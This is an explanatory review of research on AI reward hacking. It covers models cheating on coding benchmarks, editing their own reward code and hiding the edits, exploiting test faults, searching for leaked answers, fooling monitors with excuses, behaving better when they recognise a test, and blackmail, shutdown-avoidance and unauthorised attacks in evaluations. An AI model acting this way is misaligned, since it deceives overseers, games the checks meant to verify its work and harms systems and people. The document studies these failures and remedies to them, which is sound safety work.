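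ImpossibleBench measures what finished models do, so by itself it can't show that flawed training environments caused the cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) provide more direct evidence in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in coding environments they knew it could hack, then tested it on ImpossibleBench tasks it hadn't trained on. Its cheating rate on the LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

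The rate rose only slightly on the SWE-bench tasks and on a set of short writing tasks whose prompts reveal a crude grading rule, such as scoring a thank-you note by how often it uses words like "grateful". The model already exploited the rules in the writing tasks often, so the rate there had less room to rise. The shortcut carried over unevenly, as the skills did in earlier experiments.

Impossible tasks are an imperfect measure of cheating because a model that notices two contradictory tests, repairs one and tells the user may be trying to help. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tasks that look solvable. In one, an agent has to use only visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but data attached to the image points to a file with the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but noticing the reference to it doesn't. Across nine current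 agents, the cheating rate averaged over ten categories ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

These averages hide large differences between categories. GPT-6 Sol's rate was 0% in software engineering and 100% in simple computation tasks set as a timed interview. Cheating in a chess environment also fell sharply when Phan and colleagues reworded the task, asking the model to demonstrate chess ability against other players instead of to beat the best chess algorithms. A single rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in a different kind of task.

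### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The result depended mainly on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated.

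| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable, and based on other evidence, it believes the model's abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

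The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR found the difference by checking for cheating. Without that check, a training program counts every successful cheat as a success, as in the last row, and adjusts the model's weights to make such cheats more likely.

### Does variety weaken shortcuts or spread them?

Some habits, such as looking for what the grader checks, earn reward in many environments at once, so training across many environments may not discourage them. It should still discourage tricks that work in one environment and fail in the others.

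Suppose a developer draws tasks equally from 1,000 environments, of which 100 are flawed, each in its own way. A trick that exploits one particular flaw earns reward in 0.1% of tasks. The habit of searching for flaws could earn reward in all 100 flawed environments, or 10% of tasks. If the collection grows to 10,000 environments with the same share of flaws, the trick works in only 0.01% of tasks, but the habit could still earn reward in 10%. Searching wastes turns in the sound environments, but a model can avoid most of that waste by searching only when honest work has failed.

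The agents in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 levels and still learned to run to the end, because the coin was at the end of every level. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make an agent pursue them anywhere. The agent needed variation in the feature that the shortcut relied on. By the same reasoning, training on 1,000 applications that share a grading weakness would do little to discourage a model from exploiting it.

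Anthropic saw a habit spread between environments while training Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments' prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared in tasks that never mentioned one. The model had also learned to add many disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a more general version of the reviewer habit in an OpenAI model before its alignment training. Nearly any interaction, especially one that touched on reward, made that model reason at great length about what the environment was really about.

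Gui tested whether models search for leaked answers when there are none to find. He gave eight models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, and ran each task three times. He blocked the network, made the files read-only, and removed all later versions from the project history. Nearly every model still tried to find the existing fix in at least some tasks, and at least one model tried in 18 of the 20 tasks. The models usually tried an honest solution first, then searched the project history, and finally looked through the rest of the disk. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project and restore an earlier version, so the fix might still be in the repository.

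Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments that leaked answers. The DeepSeek model's reasoning fits that explanation, but he didn't train any models to test it. Human programmers also check whether someone has already fixed a bug, and Phan and colleagues point out that finding a published solution can be a legitimate way to meet an ordinary request. Still, a model can evidently code well without this habit. When Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, he found only one query, about installed packages, which he considers normal engineering.

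Gui's results seem to conflict with ImpossibleBench on when models cheat. Gui found the most attempts on the hardest tasks, as the GRPO arithmetic would suggest, while ImpossibleBench found that models cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks. But Gui counted all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. ImpossibleBench counted only cheats that passed the tests, and a model may need to understand a complicated project before it can cheat successfully.

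These results show that a shortcut can become a habit that persists in tasks where it earns no reward. They don't show that adding environments strengthens the habit, because none of the experiments varied the number of environments while keeping the share of flawed ones constant. For now, the CoinRun results offer the most useful guidance, which is that developers should look for flaws that environments have in common before looking for unusual ones.

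### Hidden tests, stricter instructions and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues tested several remedies on ImpossibleBench. The table shows how often two models cheated on tasks with conflicting tests before and after each remedy.

| Change | Model | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
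| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The stricter instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, instead of passing all the tests. They worked less well for o3, which still cheated on 33% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The option to stop made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1 than to the two OpenAI models.

Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored most of the honest performance. It also blocked Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, but models could still write code that recognised the tests' inputs. On average, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the honest success rate from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

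General appeals to honesty were less reliable. Phan and colleagues tried prompts that included either "Don't cheat!" or a sentence telling the model to submit its own work. These additions often reduced cheating substantially but never reliably prevented it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

All these figures come from finished models, and the same remedies may work differently during training. For example, if a model can stop but scores 0 for stopping and 1 for a successful hack, GRPO will teach it to hack. The developer has to reward stopping when a task is broken but not when it is merely hard, which requires knowing which tasks are broken. Hiding the tests prevents a model from tailoring its code to them, but overly strict tests still reject honest solutions.

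The remedy for leaked answers is to remove them. Gui cites a report by the coding software company Cursor, which found that one leading model had retrieved an existing fix in most of its successful attempts. The model's score fell substantially once Cursor sealed the project history and blocked the web. Searching earns no further reward in a sealed environment, but Gui's own experiment shows that models that have already learned to search may keep doing so.

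Training a model beforehand to follow written principles also gave limited protection. Khursheed and colleagues taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, then trained it in the hackable environments. It still learned to cheat on coding tasks, even when they kept rewarding it for following the rules during this training. However, it exploited the crude grading rules in the short writing tasks less often than the model without this preparation.

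### Reviewing successful attempts

A developer can also have a second language model read high-scoring attempts and look for cheating. Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as monitors on attempts that had passed impossible tasks. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench projects. In one cheat that a monitor missed, the model being monitored was supposed to make a program prefer new option names over outdated ones. It did the opposite to pass the altered test, and justified this as compatibility with older software.

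If such a monitor sets the reward, training reinforces the hacks that the monitor can't recognise. Suppose it catches 65% of hacks and the program gives those a score of 0. If the only success in a group of eight is a hack, it still gets its full advantage of +2.65 the other 35% of the time. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoids training against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

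A monitor is more useful for finding bad environments. If it catches 42% of hacks and an environment has produced five, it has a 93% chance of flagging at least one. The developer can then repair or remove the environment, and the model gets no reward for hiding its hacks better. This calculation optimistically assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent, but an excuse that gets past the monitor once may get past it every time. Models may also become better at making excuses. Monitors caught a smaller share of the hacks by Khursheed and colleagues' rule-trained models than of those by the model without that training.

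### Withdrawn environments and paused training

When Anthropic noticed the notes to "the reviewer", it discarded three days of training, changed the environments responsible, and continued from an earlier version of the model. By spring, its teams were producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt its software and review process. During the freeze, it flagged problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration in more than 10% of the environments in use. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

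Some flawed environments still got through. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Better detection therefore isn't enough if the people who build environments can easily overrule the warnings.

In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In response, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also added a classifier that detects attempts to escape from an environment, and it says it designed the training version to avoid encouraging models to evade it. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had also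 paused some of its training for two weeks. In August, OpenAI was still holding back many workloads involving its Astra models until they met stricter security requirements.

These pauses dealt at least as much with containment as with rewards. A stronger barrier can keep a model from reaching the internet, but it doesn't change what earns reward inside the environment. Anthropic's freeze in April addressed the rewards more directly. The company believes its repairs prevented more severe incidents, partly because a model it deliberately trained on 80 hackable environments later attacked computer systems in simulations. It hasn't reported comparing otherwise identical training runs with and without the repairs, which would show how much they helped.

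Flawed environments may also explain only part of what went wrong. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic looked for the origin of one failure, in which a model saw evidence that it was connected to the real internet but misread it in ways that justified continuing its task. The company found examples of this reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs, but it didn't become more common during training, so the environments apparently weren't rewarding it directly. Adding more environments designed to teach good conduct made this reasoning less common.

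## Whether dispositions learned in training appear elsewhere

A model rewarded for cheating on coding tests might learn only to cheat on coding tests, or it might learn a *disposition*, a tendency that appears across many situations, such as trying to satisfy the grader instead of the user. To find out which, researchers reward a model for taking shortcuts in some environments, then test it in others where those shortcuts don't exist.

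### From flattery to editing the reward

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a language model in a series of environments that allowed increasingly serious cheating. The series began with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. By the end, the model could earn reward by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then put the model in a new environment where it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A version without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts.

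The trained model's rate would have produced about 137 edits in 100,000 attempts, so chance can't explain the difference. But that rate was only 0.14%, and it came after training on tasks where a high reward required cheating. Cheating would probably make up a much smaller share of successful attempts in ordinary training.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on a small scale with GPT-4o mini. At each stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its high-scoring attempts before moving to the next task. In three runs with one attempt per task, the model never edited its reward, and two of the runs stopped early because it produced too few successful cheats to train on. The researchers then let the model see its score, reflect and try again while it produced the training examples. After training on these examples, the model edited its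 reward at least once in two of three runs.

Reflection also led to cheating without training. On one checklist task, GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, but it cheated in 2% of sessions where it could reflect and retry. Among the stronger models, the highest rate was 97%. A model that cheats on a new task therefore may not have learned to cheat in earlier environments. The counts may overstate how deceptive the models were. In some attempts, the model edited the checklist because it was trying to finish the remaining items, although the prompt said it was too late for that.

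In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of much milder cheating, in which the grading rule is gamed in a harmless task such as writing a poem. The models then gamed new tasks and preferred graders who knew less. One of them, GPT-4.1, also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions and tried to avoid shutdown. However, these models learned by imitating written examples, so the experiment doesn't show how often reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

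*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence that one kind of reward hacking can lead to another. Models that learned to cheat in an environment based on a number puzzle also cheated on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. They cheated less often on LeetCode, whose harder problems also make cheating harder.

Reward hacking can also spread between very different kinds of task. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to exploit coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised its rate of coding exploits from 4.2% to 28.3%. But a detector trained to recognise one of these behaviours was poor at recognising the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detectors scored 0.55 to 0.62 when transferring to or from coding exploits,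 compared with 0.75 to 0.77 between sycophancy and a preference for long answers. The detectors would probably transfer better if a single internal tendency produced both sycophancy and coding exploits, although they may have picked up on superficial features of each task.

### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of bad conduct. The standard example is a model that learns to write insecure code and then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Anthropic found that models that learned reward hacking in its own training environments also became misaligned in this way. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the result depended on Anthropic's models and methods, so a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment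 from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026).

The experiments used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The models solved competition programming problems in an environment with three deliberate faults. These let a program end early with a success signal, return an object that compared as equal to any expected answer, or alter the file that configures the tests.

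A model can't exploit a fault until it finds it, so the team tried two ways of telling the model about the hacks. In the *prompted* runs, the instructions described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In the *document* runs, the team trained the model first on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the hacks, then on 100,000 ordinary examples of following instructions, and finally in the faulty environment, with no mention of hacks in the prompt.

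The team measured misalignment with six tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses. Two tests consist of questions on topics such as the model's goals. In a third, called Monitor Disruption, the model learns that a company is about to install a system that detects misaligned AI, and it has information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if regulators catch one more human manager breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation.

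All four models learned to hack under most settings in the prompted runs, but only the Olmo models did in the document runs. The table shows the rates of misbehavior, in percent, for some of the most misaligned models. The prompted runs in the table had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Training | Model | Average of six tests | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
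| Prompted | Olmo 7B | 4.0 | 1 | 18 |
| Prompted | gpt-oss-20b | 4.1 | 18 | 4 |
| Prompted | Olmo 32B | 6.4 | 7 | 27 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8 | 4 | 65 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0 | 10 | 39 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3 | 9 | 25 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

Most of the misbehaviour came from the two workplace scenarios. On the two sets of questions, these models gave misaligned answers at most 7.5% of the time. Each average in the table equals the sum of these four rates divided by six, so the rates on the remaining two tests were practically zero. In the first document run of Olmo 7B, Frame Colleague alone accounts for 84% of the total. The second run differed only in its random seed, but its rate on that test was 26 percentage points lower.

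The team also trained a control for each model in the same environment with the faults removed. Most of the prompted models misbehaved more than their controls in the two workplace scenarios, but gpt-oss-120b differed little from its control. In the document runs, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control. The result for Olmo 7B is less certain, because its control also became somewhat more misaligned. A configuration mistake produced a third set of runs that combined the documents with the prompt. All four models learned to hack in these runs, but gpt-oss-120b became significantly less misaligned.

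Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking appeared consistently but emergent misalignment did not. They suggest that some models may have learned the hacks almost by rote. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the models often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then hacked it anyway. Open models of this size may also just show less emergent misalignment on these tests. When the team fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the standard method for inducing emergent misalignment, its average misalignment rose by only about 4 points.

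### A stronger effect in a larger model

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, from the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench. The prompt hinted at two hacks: ending the program before the tests ran, and writing the expected answers into the code. Each run had only 24 updates.

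Their misalignment score averages ten measures, two of which are versions of Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague. The other eight are ratings of the model's behavior in simulated conversations, such as whether it deceives the user or cooperates with harmful requests. The score rose as the model began to hack, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. The five runs in which the model learned to hack ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. These scores can't be compared with the Institute's percentages, because one of the ratings covers anything "disappointing" that the model does.

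The difference between the two experiments may come from the models, the tests or the environments. Jose and Stastny's model could seldom pass honestly because the tests were wrong, and this kind of environment reinforces hacking most strongly. Once nearly every attempt used a hack, GRPO had no differences in reward left to learn from, and in a related set of runs misalignment stopped rising at that point. The change came from a fairly short period of training, when the model switched from honest attempts to hacks.

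### A general trait or a reaction to context

A model that learned to cheat on code and later frames a colleague seems to have learned a general trait, because the two tasks have almost nothing in common. But misbehaviour can also depend on details that resemble the model's training.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained both fish and a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions normally. It never gave a misaligned answer to a user who said they were bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was on a fishing trip instead.

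A second experiment trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when it was told to format its answer as a Python string. The questions had nothing to do with programming, so the misbehaviour extended beyond code, but it depended on the requested format. Even with only 5% insecure code, the model gave some misaligned answers when asked for that format.

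This matters for training across thousands of environments because a few flawed ones would be a small part of the mixture, and a developer who tests the finished model with ordinary questions could miss what it learned from them. However, Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning in their experiments, and the effect may be weaker with reinforcement learning.

Part of the misalignment may also come from how researchers set up the experiments. In its prompted runs, the Institute told the model not to hack and then rewarded it for hacking. This may have taught the model to disobey instructions, which a faulty environment without such a prompt wouldn't do. In the document runs, the documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues also had to replace the original judges, which counted gibberish and misread questions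 as misalignment. The controls without faults still suggest that hacking itself has an effect in some models, but they don't show how large that effect would be in ordinary training.

Another experiment by Jose and Stastny helps explain why a model would connect cheating with other misconduct. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, then trained it to hack. The resulting model justified ethical choices by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. The traits a model picks up when it learns to cheat therefore seem to depend partly on what it associates with cheating. Ordinary text presumably links cheating with dishonesty and ill will, so a model that learns to cheat may take on some of those traits.

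### Recognizing a test

Models can earn reward in many environments by working out what a grader checks, so training may also make them better at recognizing when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, reported that a model's rate of showing this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured the same tendency in two Olmo 3 models at four stages of training: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and a final version trained for reasoning. They gave each version 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and sampled three answers to each. GPT-5.4 judged whether the text showed awareness of a test.

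| Stage | 7B, any sign | 7B, explicit | 32B, any sign | 32B, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Preference optimization | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Reasoning | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

The largest relative increase in signs of test awareness came with supervised fine-tuning. The 32-billion-parameter model showed a further rise in the final stage, but the smaller model ended slightly below its level after fine-tuning. The judge considered nearly all of the added signs weak or ambiguous. Explicit awareness was rarer in the finished models than in the base models. For the larger model, it fell from 16 answers out of 3,000 to 4. These results give little support to the idea that reinforcement learning generally makes models more aware of tests, though a single honesty benchmark may not bring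 out the awareness seen in the OpenAI run.

Counting such statements may also miss cases where a model's internal activity reflects that a prompt looks like a test but its answer doesn't mention one. Heidari and colleagues found that the models' internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary conversations, even in the base models, but this difference hardly predicted which answers would mention a test.

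A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is. Golechha and colleagues tried 24 additions to the instructions of a misaligned Olmo 32B model. Telling the model that it was being evaluated reduced misalignment more than telling it to behave well. In Monitor Disruption, every answer they found with explicit reasoning about being tested was aligned. They tested only two models and have little confidence in the result, but the problem has already affected assessments of commercial models. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

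### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

If cheating in training spreads to other behavior because models associate it with bad conduct, a developer might limit the spread by presenting the cheating as acceptable. *Inoculation prompting* does this by telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, or even asking for it. The developer removes the instruction when deploying the model.

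Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a simple model of why this could work. In simplified form, the change in an unwanted behaviour when the instruction is absent is

$$\Delta T\approx k\,(T^{*}-T_s)$$

T* is the level of the behaviour that the reward favours, and T_s is its level before training when the instruction is present. The factor k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

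Suppose a model normally hacks in 5% of attempts, and the reward favours hacking in 90%. Ordinary training raises the rate by 85 points. If the instruction alone raises it to 70%, training adds only 20 points. If half of that increase carries over to prompts without the instruction (k = 0.5), the rate there rises by 10 points. An instruction that brings out more hacking before training should therefore work better, as Wichers and colleagues found. But k also applies to useful skills, so if it is low, the model will lose much of the coding ability it gained in training when the instruction is removed.

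Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, similarly argue that when an instruction already accounts for the behaviour, the model is under less pressure to change how it behaves in general. They found that the instruction has to fit the behaviour, and note that the model may learn to show the behaviour only when triggered. Part of the benefit may not depend on permission. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Riché and Warncke attribute some of it to training with any fixed prompt, because the model can learn to confine the trained behaviour to that prompt.

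Jose and Stastny report the most favourable results. When the prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable, Llama-3.3-70B still learned to hack but was about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt with Olmo 7B and got no clear benefit. The model learned to hack fastest when the prompt asked it to, and inoculated models had the highest rates of misconduct in the two workplace scenarios. But they did only one run per prompt, so much of the variation could be chance.

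Inoculation prompting is less reliable at preventing reward hacking itself. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models hacked between 23.3% and 45.1% of coding tasks, depending on the test's system prompt. Uninoculated models hacked 49.8% under the prompt that matched training. The inoculated rates were uncertain by 10 to 17 points, so the method may have had almost no effect under some prompts.

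The instruction can also become a trigger for misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer wrongly. Given the same instruction later, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In a separate experiment, some inoculated models returned to the unwanted behaviour even when given the opposite instruction. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced misalignment under the original instruction from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1. Reinforcement learning usually includes such reasoning and uses the model's own attempts, so it may cause fewer of these problems, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test that.

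A developer might prefer to teach the model beforehand that hacking is acceptable, so that later training needs no special prompt. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in environments. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. This suggests that a model's stated beliefs about cheating are a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it.

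Despite these limits, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. Repairing a faulty environment is better when the developer can do it, because an inoculated model still learns the hack.

### Whether good habits spread

There is less evidence on desirable dispositions. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an attempt to teach honest work directly. In early experiments, the company's model often looked for published fixes when it was supposed to repair code itself. The developers had the model reflect on its faulty reasoning in these cases, rewrite the step where it went wrong, and continue as the task required. They then trained on the corrected attempts before the main reinforcement learning stage. This improved the model's alignment, according to the report. But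 the examples came from the kind of cheating the developers wanted to stop, so this is weak evidence that honesty spreads to unrelated work.

Good behaviour learned from documents may not last. Jose and Stastny cite work at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues (2026), who trained models on texts about aligned behaviour. The models did better in situations close to those in the texts, but the improvement disappeared in more realistic tests or after further reasoning training. Khursheed and colleagues taught their model written rules, which had a similarly uneven effect.

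It is also unclear whether a model that learns to check its work in one kind of task will do so in others. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the trained agents that recovered better from inserted mistakes were working in environments they had trained in. A useful test would be to train a model to check its code, then see whether it also checks a calendar booking or a calculation in a report when it isn't rewarded for doing so.

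### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This looks like a disposition to work for the grader, but no one has shown that a particular training environment caused it. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model from reinforcement learning runs that began in May and June. METR's investigation didn't cover the earlier incidents during training. According to The Decoder, METR says that experimentally removing specific parts of the training data would help show how they influenced the agents' behaviour.
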